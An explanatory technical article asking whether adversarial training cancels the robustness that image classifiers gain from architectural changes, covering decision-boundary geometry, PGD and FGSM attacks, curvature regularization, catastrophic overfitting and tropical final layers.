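# Does adversarial training cancel the robustness gained from changing a network's architecture?

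## Decision boundaries, attacks and adversarial training

A neural network that classifies images can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks the same to a person. To make such a copy, called an adversarial example, an attacker computes a small change to the pixels that causes the error. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) reports that such a change exists for virtually any image a standard network classifies correctly.

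Researchers try to remove the weakness in two broad ways. They can change how the network learns, mainly through adversarial training, which teaches it on adversarial examples made during training, or they can change its architecture, meaning the layers and operations that make it up. Pasque, Teska and colleagues (2024), in *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks*, describe a case where the benefits of the two mostly did not add up. A redesigned final layer made an ordinarily trained network much harder to fool than one without it, but adversarial training erased nearly all of that lead. They attribute this to adversarial training straightening the network's decision boundaries, which "appears to negate" the layer's effect. It is an open question whether that explanation is right and how far it applies beyond this one unusual layer.

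### The decision boundary

A classifier computes a score for each class from an input x and predicts the class with the highest score. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, x is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a pair of classes, i and j, as the set of x with f_i(x) = f_j(x), where f_i is the score of class i.

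With two classes and a linear classifier, the geometry takes one line. Let f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and the sign of f decides the class. The boundary is the flat surface w·x + b = 0, and the distance from x to it is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, also give the shortest change that reaches the boundary: −f(x)·w / ‖w‖². Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1). The score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, and so the distance is 1. Adding (−0.6, −0.8) carries x to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is zero, and the slightest further step in that direction flips the class. Note that doubling w and b doubles every score and leaves the distance alone. A large score is no evidence of a large distance.

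A deep network has a curved boundary and no such formula. The DeepFool algorithm, from the paper of the same name, treats the network as linear at the current point and moves to the boundary of that linear approximation. It repeats this from each new point until the predicted class changes. The perturbation it returns crosses the network's boundary, but a shorter one may exist. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that practical attacks in general give only an upper bound on the true distance.

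How easily an input can be attacked depends on its distance from the decision boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues warn that a curved boundary is not in general easier to attack than a flat one at the same distance, which matters for any claim about "straightening" the boundary.

### Budgets and scores

The distance to the boundary depends on the norm used to measure a change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. For a linear classifier, the ℓ∞ distance is |w·x + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the example above, this distance is 5/7, or about 0.71, so moving both coordinates by that much in the right directions reaches the boundary.

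The choice of norm matters far more in 3,072 dimensions than in two. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a linear classifier whose weights are all +1 or −1 gives an image a score of 30. The image's ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, where the score is 0, is 30/√3072, or about 0.54. Its ℓ∞ distance is 30/3072, or just under 0.01, so the classifier's answer can be changed by shifting every pixel value by about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image, which is too little to see.

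The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets every colour value move by up to eight brightness steps. The minimal perturbation is the smallest change that alters the predicted class, so its size equals the distance to the decision boundary. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attacks that maximize the network's loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) within a fixed budget from attacks that look for the minimal perturbation.

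Two summary figures follow, and Dong and colleagues give formulas for both. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate counts only the inputs that the network classified correctly beforehand, and is the share of those that the attack turns into errors. If an attack never repairs an existing mistake, then

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

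where clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank two networks in opposite orders. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) lists CIFAR-10 results for two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-18 and a much wider relative called WideResNet. The ResNet-18 has 79.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% robust accuracy, while the WideResNet has 87.3% and 45.8%. By the formula above, the attack succeeds on about 45.0% of the images that the ResNet-18 classified correctly and about 47.5% of those that the WideResNet did. The WideResNet therefore has the higher robust accuracy even though the attack succeeds against it more often, because it classified more images correctly before the attack.

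Both figures also depend on the perturbation budget ε. Robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of test inputs whose distance to a wrong answer is greater than ε, and plotting it against ε gives a falling curve. Scionis and colleagues stress that the curves of two networks can cross, so the network that is more robust at 8/255 can be less robust at another budget.

### Projected gradient descent

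Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack within a fixed budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the reference method for both attacking and training. The ℓ∞ version of PGD holds the network's weights fixed and runs as follows.

1. Start from the image plus a random perturbation inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that would raise the loss.
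3. Move every value by a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Project back into the budget: wherever the total change exceeds ε, cut it to ε. Cut any value outside the valid pixel range as well.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the predicted class is wrong.

With ε = 8 and a step of 2, a colour value of 100 might start at 105, move to 107 and then to 109, and be brought back to 108, the edge of the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient scaled to unit length and projects onto a ball instead of a box (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026, *NERO-Net*). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a simpler attack that takes a single step of size ε.

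Attacks that take more steps can lower a network's measured accuracy. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8 and measured 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A robust accuracy therefore means little without the name and strength of the attack.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They had restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The conjecture depends on the gradients being informative. Some networks have gradient masking, which means their gradients point the attack in unhelpful directions and it misses adversarial examples that exist.

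### Adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on unaltered data small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, with θ for the weights, δ for the perturbation, y for the true label and L for the loss, the objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

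The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. In practice the two alternate. PGD perturbs each image in a batch against the current weights, a training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and the process repeats with the next batch. Danskin's theorem justifies the weight update if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the worst-case loss falls steadily during training.

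Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step PGD at ε = 8, reached 87.3% clean accuracy and the 45.8% robust accuracy already quoted. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy under standard training. Later models have achieved higher robust accuracy. *Auto-ART*, a 2026 study of automated robustness testing, lists robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% at 8/255 for ten CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. Adversarial training also takes up to fifty times as much computation as standard training, by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' estimate, which is one reason to hope that an architectural change requiring little computation could provide some of the robustness.

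Geometrically, adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the data and lowers its curvature there.

### Four networks

An architectural change is a change to the network's layers, activations, normalization, depth or width. More data, a new loss function or a penalty added during training do not count. Three examples:

- Activation function: replace the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner there, with a smooth curve.
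- Normalization layer: add or remove batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using the statistics of the current batch of images.
- Final layer: replace the usual weighted sums with something else, as Pasque and colleagues did when they scored each class by a distance to a learned point.

Testing whether adversarial training cancels the benefit of such a change requires four networks: the original and changed architectures, each trained once with standard training and once with adversarial training. Pasque and colleagues trained all four on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50 as the original architecture. The table shows the networks' robust accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD at 4/255, converted from error rates.

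| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Original final layer | 13.28% | 34.92% |
| Changed final layer | 28.46% | 35.33% |
| Gain from the change | 15.18 points | 0.41 points |

Changing the architecture adds 15.18 points without adversarial training but only 0.41 with it, so the interaction is 0.41 − 15.18 = −14.77 points. None of the four networks is strong, as each misclassifies around 30% of unaltered images, but the pattern is clear. Equivalently, adversarial training adds 21.64 points to the original architecture and only 6.87 to the changed one. Because the interaction is the same either way, these figures don't show whether adversarial training removed the layer's benefit or whether both methods supply the same robustness, which a network can use only once.

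Adversarial training can also increase the benefit of changing a network's architecture. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks learned to classify well under standard training but predicted only a single class when trained against PGD. Extra capacity helped those networks more under adversarial training than under standard training.

"Cancel" loosely describes a negative interaction and can refer to three different situations. In the simplest, the gain disappears. After adversarial training, both architectures keep the boundary equally far from the data, so no attack, however good, would reveal a difference. The CIFAR-10 figures above are consistent with this.

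Alternatively, the architectural change may still move the boundary, but the chosen attack and budget do not detect it. For example, under standard training, the ResNet-18 and WideResNet in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' 2018 results both score 0.0% against PGD at 8/255, so any difference between their boundaries is invisible at that budget. Valentim and colleagues make a related criticism of using adversarial training to search for robust architectures, which they say "conceals the architecture's contribution to robustness". Their own search uses standard training and the weak FGSM attack, because they expected a stronger one to reduce nearly every candidate's accuracy to zero.

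The change could also become harmful under adversarial training. Pasque and colleagues' results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, tentatively support this. They ran two ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255: PGD, and SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs instead of computing it. Under whichever attack did more damage to each network, the new layer raised robust accuracy from 14.33% to 31.35% with standard training but lowered it from 64.26% to 62.80% with adversarial training. The 1.46-point drop may only reflect variation between training runs. A larger drop would mean that someone already using adversarial training should keep the original architecture.

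There are three main answers. The first is that adversarial training overrides the architecture, because it pushes the decision boundary near the data into much the same shape in any network. The second is that architecture still matters, and that adversarially trained networks differ in robustness depending on choices such as width or, as *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues, how sharply the activation function bends. The third is that changing the architecture never made the network more robust, so adversarial training had no gain to cancel. On this view, the attacks on the ordinarily trained network had missed adversarial examples.

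## How adversarial training changes the shape of the boundary

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from the data points and makes it straighter near them. The two changes tend to occur together, but either could happen without the other.

### Distance and curvature

If a CIFAR-10 image lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from a flat decision boundary, an attacker who heads straight for the boundary needs a perturbation of length 0.5, but random noise has to be far longer. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest path, so typically only about 1/√3072, or 1.8%, of the noise's length is directed towards or away from the boundary. Noise directed towards the boundary therefore reaches it at a length of roughly 0.5 × √3072, or about 28. Noise of that length shifts a typical colour value by half of its full range, which would ruin the picture.

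If the flat boundary were replaced by a sphere of radius 0.5 centred on the image, the attacker would still need a perturbation of 0.5, but any direction would work. Random noise of about two brightness steps per colour value would therefore be enough to change the predicted class. The minimal perturbation is the same for both boundaries, so measuring distance alone can't distinguish them.

Real networks lie somewhere in between. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) point out that ordinary networks cope fairly well with random noise, although tiny adversarial perturbations fool them. They conclude that the boundary is close in a few directions and far away in most. There may be more than a few close directions. Paiton and colleagues searched around each of 100 test images for the shortest route to the boundary, then for the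 shortest route at right angles to that one, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly from each direction to the next, and random mixtures of these directions usually met the boundary at a similar distance.

Mickisch and colleagues also used DeepFool to estimate the distance to the boundary during training on three image datasets. Under standard training, the average distance jumped after the first pass through the data and then shrank, even while test accuracy was still improving. Under adversarial training, it stayed relatively high. The architecture was the same in both cases, so a shortage of capacity does not explain the shrinking. DeepFool can overestimate distances, but the two kinds of training still differ clearly.

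Paiton and colleagues note that a boundary's distance from an image limits how tightly it can curve around that image. At the boundary point nearest to the image, it cannot bend more tightly than a sphere centred on the image and passing through that point, because a tighter bend would bring another part of the boundary closer. A sphere's curvature is 1 divided by its radius, so the limit is 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 2 at a distance of 0.5. Moving the boundary away therefore rules out the tightest bends of this kind, whatever else training does. Distance sets no such limit where the boundary bulges towards the image.

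### Measuring the fall in curvature

In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks already trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN and trained them further on adversarial examples from DeepFool, for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Starting from trained networks let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of a full training run. In two-dimensional slices through the input space, the boundaries looked flatter and lay further from the image than before.

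For a quantitative comparison they turned to the curvature of the loss as a function of the input. The Hessian, H, is the table of all second derivatives of the loss, with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns for a CIFAR-10 image. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. Computing the whole table is expensive, so they estimated its effect on a direction z by comparing the gradient ∇ℓ at two points a distance h apart:

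Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

A ReLU network's class scores are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even though the slope changes abruptly from one piece to the next. The step h therefore has to be large enough to cross between pieces and measure the change in slope.

Adversarial training sharply reduced the eigenvalues, averaged over 100 random test images, on both datasets. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plot the drop but give no ratio, though in a later plot they had to clip the original network's values to fit them on the same axis as the others. The original network's curvature was also very uneven, with a few large eigenvalues among thousands of small ones.

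If the loss were exactly linear within an ℓ∞ budget, FGSM's single step would find the worst point and further steps would add nothing. In their attacks with a budget of 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under twenty-step PGD. After adversarial fine-tuning, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%, so the gap between the two attacks shrank from 37.8 points to 4.1.

A fall in the loss's curvature is only indirect evidence that the boundary has straightened. In the earlier linear example, with w = (3, 4), the boundary is perfectly straight, but the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−f) for an image of the positive class, has curvature ‖w‖²/4 = 6.25 where it crosses that boundary. Halving w and b cuts this to about 1.56 without moving the boundary. Some of the measured fall could therefore come from less extreme scores. The slices in the 2018 work suggest that the boundary itself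 also straightened, and Paiton and colleagues confirmed this in 2026 by measuring the boundary's curvature directly.

### What curvature does to the minimal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived a bound that relates the loss's curvature to the size of the perturbation an attacker needs. It applies to a two-class problem and an image x that the network classifies correctly. The prediction changes once the loss reaches a threshold t, which is log 2 for the usual log loss, so the attacker must raise the loss by c = t − ℓ(x). The length of the gradient at x is g, and the largest eigenvalue of H is ν. The derivation assumes that ν is positive, that perturbations are measured in ℓ2, and that a quadratic function approximates the loss well enough near x.

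Under the quadratic approximation, a perturbation r changes the loss by ∇ℓ·r + ½ rᵀHr. The first term is at most g‖r‖, which it reaches when r points along the gradient. The second is at most ½ν‖r‖², which it reaches when r points along the most curved direction. A successful perturbation must raise the loss by at least c, and so

½ν‖r‖² + g‖r‖ ≥ c

Solving this quadratic inequality for ‖r‖ gives the bound:

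‖r‖ ≥ (g/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With g = 1 and c = 1, the bound approaches c/g = 1, the distance for a linear loss, as ν approaches zero. It falls to (√9 − 1)/4 = 0.5 at ν = 4 and to (√49 − 1)/24 = 0.25 at ν = 24. When the slope and the required increase are fixed, more curvature lets the loss rise faster than it would at its initial slope, so a smaller perturbation may be enough.

A lower bound could be far below the true value, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added an upper bound. An attacker can always move along the most curved direction, u, so the distance needed in that direction is an upper bound. The same formula gives this distance, with g replaced by the part of the gradient that points along u. The two bounds are equal when the gradient lies entirely along u. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average alignment between the gradient and u was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning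 and 0.90 after it, where 1 means perfect alignment and two random directions would have an alignment of about 0.02. In the example with ν = 4, an alignment of 0.43 places the minimal perturbation between 0.50 and 0.61, and an alignment of 0.90 places it between 0.50 and 0.52. The lower bound is therefore close to the true minimal perturbation, as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

The weak point is the phrase "held fixed". Adversarial training changes the slope as well. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, replaced the loss in the training objective with its linear approximation. For an ℓ∞ budget, the worst-case loss then becomes the ordinary loss plus ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. To first order, in other words, adversarial training is standard training with a penalty on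 slope. Curvature enters at the next order. For an ℓ2 budget, the reasoning behind the bound above limits the worst-case loss to

ℓ(x) + εg + ½ε²ν

so training can push the worst case down by reducing the slope, the curvature or both. The required increase c changes too: a network that is less sure of its answer on the unaltered image starts closer to the threshold. The bound therefore makes straightening a plausible source of robustness without showing how much of the gain it supplies. It also offers a way to compare architectural changes, according to which of g, c and ν each one alters.

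### Reducing curvature without adversarial training

Lower curvature might be a by-product of robustness and contribute little to it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with a regularizer, an extra penalty in the training objective, which they called CURE, for curvature regularization. They started from networks with standard training and fine-tuned them for 20 epochs on the ordinary loss plus a multiple of

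‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where z is the direction of an FGSM step, scaled to unit length. The penalty is large when the gradient changes quickly along that direction. CURE does compute gradients at slightly altered images, but it never trains the network to classify those images correctly, which is the defining step of adversarial training.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy. The attack on CIFAR-10 was twenty-step PGD at 8/255, and the attack on SVHN was ten-step PGD at 12/255.

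| | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.9% / 0.0% | 81.2% / 36.3% | 79.4% / 43.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% / 0.0% | 83.1% / 41.4% | 87.3% / 45.8% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 96.3% / 0.9% | 91.1% / 28.4% | 93% / 33% |

CURE, which penalizes only curvature, reached between 83% and 90% of adversarial training's robust accuracy. This makes it unlikely that straightening is only a side effect. The profile of eigenvalues after CURE also closely resembled the one after adversarial fine-tuning. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may exist because adversarial training has effects that a second-order analysis misses, or because they did not find the best settings for CURE.

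Gradient masking could have made the WideResNet look more robust than it was. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered its robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and the gradient-free SPSA attack was less effective, leaving 44.5%. These results were reassuring by the standards of 2018, but AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that researchers now commonly use for such checks, did not yet exist.

CURE also does not isolate the effect of curvature. A network can satisfy the penalty by making its gradients small everywhere, since the difference between two small gradients is also small. This would lower g in the bound. The experiment supports the claim that a network can gain most of this robustness by smoothing its loss with a penalty that targets curvature, but it doesn't show that lower curvature alone produces the gain.

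Later researchers used the idea mainly to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) combines training on a single-step attack with a penalty on departures from linearity. The resulting CIFAR-10 network had 44.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 43.4% for one trained with seven-step PGD. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) groups CURE-type curvature penalties with other methods that use second-order information, and itself uses such information to choose the attack's step size during training.

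### Evidence for more complicated boundaries

*Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, 2022) describes what looks like the opposite effect. It concludes that robust networks have more complex decision boundaries than ordinary ones, where complexity means the number of linear segments in the boundary.

For each training image, they found the 3,072 nearest images of another class, as many as there are input dimensions. A single flat boundary can separate one point from that many others, provided the points are not specially arranged. They then found the point closest to the original image in the neighbours' convex hull, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If robustness requires the network to keep the original label as far out as that point, the boundary needs at least one more segment, because any flat surface with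 all the neighbours on one side has all their averages on that side too.

The shortest such distance in the dataset is a threshold, R*. Above it, robust training needs extra segments somewhere, provided the blended image still belongs to the original class. For CIFAR-10, R* is 0.578 in ℓ2, less than half the distance of 2.751 between the closest pair of images from different classes. Common training budgets easily exceed this threshold. Changing 340 colour values by 8/255 each is enough to do so. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the threshold is more than half the distance between the closest images from different classes, so the method is inconclusive.

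To test trained networks, Kienitz and colleagues used 132 blended points from CIFAR-10, each less than half of that 2.751 from its original image. They took thirteen published robust models and retrained the same architectures from scratch without the robust methods. In the four pairs listed in the main text, the robust models gave the blended point the same class as the original image in 79% to 94% of cases, compared with 50% to 62% for the ordinary models. A model has to bend its boundary around the blended point to keep the class the same, so they infer that the robust models' boundaries are more complex.

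This test is indirect because nobody counted the segments in any network, and 132 points are a small sample of the input space. The inference also requires the network to classify the neighbours of each blended point correctly. A network that gets some of them wrong needs no extra bend around that point, and adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unaltered images. Still, the difference between the two groups is large and in the same direction in all four pairs.

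The blended images may also help explain why robustness reduces accuracy. Most are blurs with no recognizable object, so forcing a network to label them is close to training it on wrong labels. When Kienitz and colleagues added a larger set of such points to the CIFAR-10 training data with the original images' labels, accuracy held up on the training images but fell on test images.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, describe it as the consensus that adversarial training loses clean accuracy because it creates overly complicated boundaries. They dispute only the usual explanation for those boundaries, which is that the network has not learned the hardest adversarial examples well enough. They measured how far an attack moved the class scores of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and found that the scores moved less when the attack succeeded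 than when it failed. Since the scores were already stable on the images where it succeeded, they argue that the problem is that the boundary is too close to those images.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images for which a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, was enough to change the network's prediction. Shrinking the training perturbations on these images barely affected the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved its clean accuracy. Shrinking them on the other images badly damaged robustness. They infer that full-sized perturbations on images near the boundary merely break it into fragments. Their evidence for the fragments is a set of drawings, and neither paper measures how complicated a boundary is. The experiments do establish that some of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable.

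The boundary can be both straighter and more complicated, because its curvature near a point can fall while its number of linear segments rises. For example, going once around either a square or a regular 400-sided polygon means turning through 360 degrees. The square turns 90 degrees at each of its four corners, while the polygon turns 0.9 degrees at each of its 400. The polygon has a hundred times as many linear segments as the square but never bends as sharply.

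The scales also differ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature in a small neighbourhood of each image, whereas the argument about blended points involves thousands of images, the closest of which are 2.75 apart. A robust boundary could curve only slightly near each image and still curve a good deal between them. Kienitz and colleagues distinguish the local need for extra segments from the complexity of the whole boundary, and assume that the first leads to the second.

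The theoretical argument compares the robust boundary with the simplest boundary that classifies the data correctly, and concludes that keeping a distance from every image can only add bends. But standard training finds a more complicated boundary that curves sharply near the data. Adversarial training may well remove those sharp bends while adding broader ones elsewhere.

One result suggests that both effects can appear in the same networks. Paiton and colleagues, who found flatter boundaries after adversarial training, also counted the different wrong classes across the boundary in the 50 or so closest directions. Adversarial training increased this number in most cases, and it made the mix of classes more even for all ten CIFAR-10 categories except birds and ships. Each pair of classes has its own stretch of boundary, so an image with more classes nearby has more separate stretches around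 it, even if each is straighter. Counting classes is not the same as counting linear segments, so a proper test would measure segments and curvature in one set of networks, at several distances from the data. For now, it is well supported that the boundary is straighter near the data, and plausible that it is also more complex overall.

If adversarial training makes the boundaries of two architectures alike only close to the training images, they could still differ further out. Testing with larger perturbation budgets and unseen images would reveal the difference.

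### When single-step training distorts the boundary

Straightening also depends on the attack used in training. Multi-step PGD is slow, so many researchers train against FGSM or another single-step attack. This can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks drops to almost nothing partway through training while the network stays robust to the single-step attack.

Li and Yu report that, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network trained with plain FGSM had 88.6% clean accuracy and 78.4% accuracy under FGSM, but 0.0% under a 50-step PGD attack. A network trained with seven-step PGD had lower clean accuracy (78.0%) and lower accuracy under FGSM (50.1%), but kept 43.9% under the 50-step attack.

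The failure occurs because FGSM takes a single step, which finds the worst point only if the loss keeps rising in a nearly straight line. If the loss along the attack direction peaks three brightness steps from the image and is low again at eight, FGSM lands at eight and misses the peak. PGD finds it by moving in smaller steps. Training on the FGSM examples lowers the loss at eight brightness steps but not at the peak, so a network can satisfy its training objective by making the loss curve in this way. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) describes the same weakness, in which training with large single steps may reduce the loss only near the edge of the budget while the loss inside it rises.

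Li and Yu tracked the gap between the true loss at the perturbed image and the loss predicted by a linear approximation. The gap jumped at the moment of collapse under FGSM training but stayed negligible throughout training with a multi-step method. The decision boundary also bends, and *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) summarizes an earlier hypothesis that this distortion causes the collapse.

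Teymourian and colleagues report that, shortly before the collapse, the boundary starts to wrap around the original image and its FGSM example, closing in on the space between them. A misclassified region then opens up in that space, so an attacker can fool the network more easily with a smaller step than with a larger one. Their collapsed network had trained at 8/255, and its accuracy under FGSM fell sharply at 2/255 but remained high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network has adapted to particular perturbation sizes, and they found that varying the size during training helps to prevent it.

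*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracks the collapse almost batch by batch in a ResNet-18. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The direction of the training attack, which had roughly matched that of a PGD attack, became unrelated to it. The network now showed gradient masking. Accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86%, so anyone who tested with that attack alone would have thought the network was improving.

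Researchers disagree about what causes this collapse. Pan attributes it to a drift in the network's weights. Moving in a straight line from a robust averaged version of the weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so the loss put almost no pressure on the weights to move back. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a planted trigger. In this explanation, the training perturbation itself acts as the trigger.

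The remedies are better supported than the explanations. Li and Yu's linearity penalty prevented the collapse in their experiments, which fits the idea that straightness near the data matters. But in the same comparison, starting the single step from a random point also prevented it. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.5% with the random start and 44.3% with the penalty.

A collapse can also make a comparison of architectures misleading. If two networks go through single-step training and only one collapses, a strong attack will show a large difference in robustness, but this difference is a poor guide to how the two would compare after successful adversarial training. A weak attack could make the collapsed network look more robust. Testing each network with many-step PGD, and with an attack that does not use gradients, guards against both mistakes.

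## The view that adversarial training overrides the architecture

Standard training teaches a network to classify the training images correctly but does little to directly control where the decision boundary runs between them. Many boundaries fit the images equally well, and the architecture influences which one the network learns. Adversarial training removes much of this freedom because it penalizes a boundary for passing within ε of a training image, whatever the architecture. If an architecture resists attacks because of the boundary shape it tends to produce, and adversarial training replaces that shape with another, the architecture's contribution is lost.

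The argument fails if the architecture's robustness comes from something other than the shape of the decision boundary, or if adversarial training controls that shape only loosely. If the argument holds, the architecture's gain in robustness should disappear for the kind of perturbation used in training, since the training objective covers it, but could remain for larger perturbations or ones measured in another norm.

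### The tropical network

Pasque and colleagues tried to change the boundary's shape by giving an image classifier a last layer taken from *Tropical neural networks and its applications to classifying phylogenetic trees* (2023). That paper used the layer as the first in a network for sorting evolutionary trees. "Tropical" refers to tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication.

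The lower layers of an image classifier turn the pixels into a list of features, x. An ordinary final layer computes a weighted sum of these features for each class. The tropical layer instead stores a point p for each class and computes the tropical distance from x to that point:

d(x, p) = max over i of (x_i − p_i) − min over i of (x_i − p_i)

The network predicts the class whose point is nearest. Suppose x = (4, 1, 2) and the two class points are (1, 0, 2) and (3, 3, 0). The differences from the first point are 3, 1 and 0, so its distance is 3 − 0 = 3. The differences from the second are 1, −2 and 2, so its distance is 2 − (−2) = 4, and the network predicts the first class. Adding the same constant to every feature changes neither distance. The layer needs no extra weights, and both versions of the ResNet-50 have 23,666,378 trainable parameters.

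With an ordinary final layer, the boundary between two classes is a single flat surface in feature space, because the difference between two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The tropical boundary is the set of points equally far from two class points, and it consists of flat pieces that can meet at corners. Pasque and colleagues work this out for three features. Only the differences between features matter, so the third can be fixed at zero and the boundary drawn as a line in two dimensions. For class points at (0, 0, 0) and (1, −0.5, 0), that line has five segments, with slopes alternating between 1 and 2. If the second point moves to (1, −1, 0), the segments merge into one straight line. The layer's boundary can therefore be bent or straight, and adversarial training could straighten it just by moving the class points.

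All of this describes the boundary in feature space, but an attacker changes pixels. The boundary in pixel space also depends on the layers below, which for CIFAR-10 are the rest of a ResNet-50, so the corners of the final layer are only one reason it bends.

### Three final layers under attack

Besides the ordinary and tropical layers, Pasque and colleagues tested a maxout layer, which computes each class score as the difference between two maxima. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, all three sat on top of the same ResNet-50. The table gives the attack success rate after standard training and then after adversarial training with ℓ∞ PGD. The rates are converted from the published test errors, assuming that no attack turned a wrong classification into a right one. SLIDE is an ℓ1 attack, so its budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. The budgets were 1.74 in ℓ1, 0.87 in ℓ2 and 4/255 in ℓ∞.

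| Attack | Ordinary layer | Maxout layer | Tropical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE (ℓ1) | 35.4% → 15.1% | 37.0% → 15.0% | 32.0% → 15.9% |
| PGD (ℓ2) | 83.8% → 52.1% | 97.1% → 51.9% | 62.5% → 51.8% |
| PGD (ℓ∞) | 81.1% → 48.6% | 93.5% → 48.1% | 59.8% → 48.3% |
| SPSA (ℓ∞) | 77.0% → 34.0% | 80.0% → 34.9% | 43.4% → 33.9% |

The evidence that adversarial training overrides the architecture is much stronger with the maxout results than it would be from a comparison of two layers alone. After standard training, the success rate of ℓ∞ PGD varied by 33.7 percentage points depending on the final layer. After adversarial training, it varied by half a point. The maxout network was the easiest to fool after standard training and the tropical network the hardest, but after adversarial training they were about equally easy to fool.

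The same thing happened on the other two datasets, where the networks were much smaller. Under ℓ∞ PGD, the three test errors on MNIST ranged from 8.7% to 39.8% after standard training and from 3.2% to 3.9% after adversarial training. On SVHN, the range shrank from 61.9–95.9% to 35.3–37.2%. SVHN is weaker evidence that adversarial training cancels a gain, because even after standard training the tropical layer did worse than the ordinary one under both PGD attacks. Its advantage on SVHN came from the other attacks.

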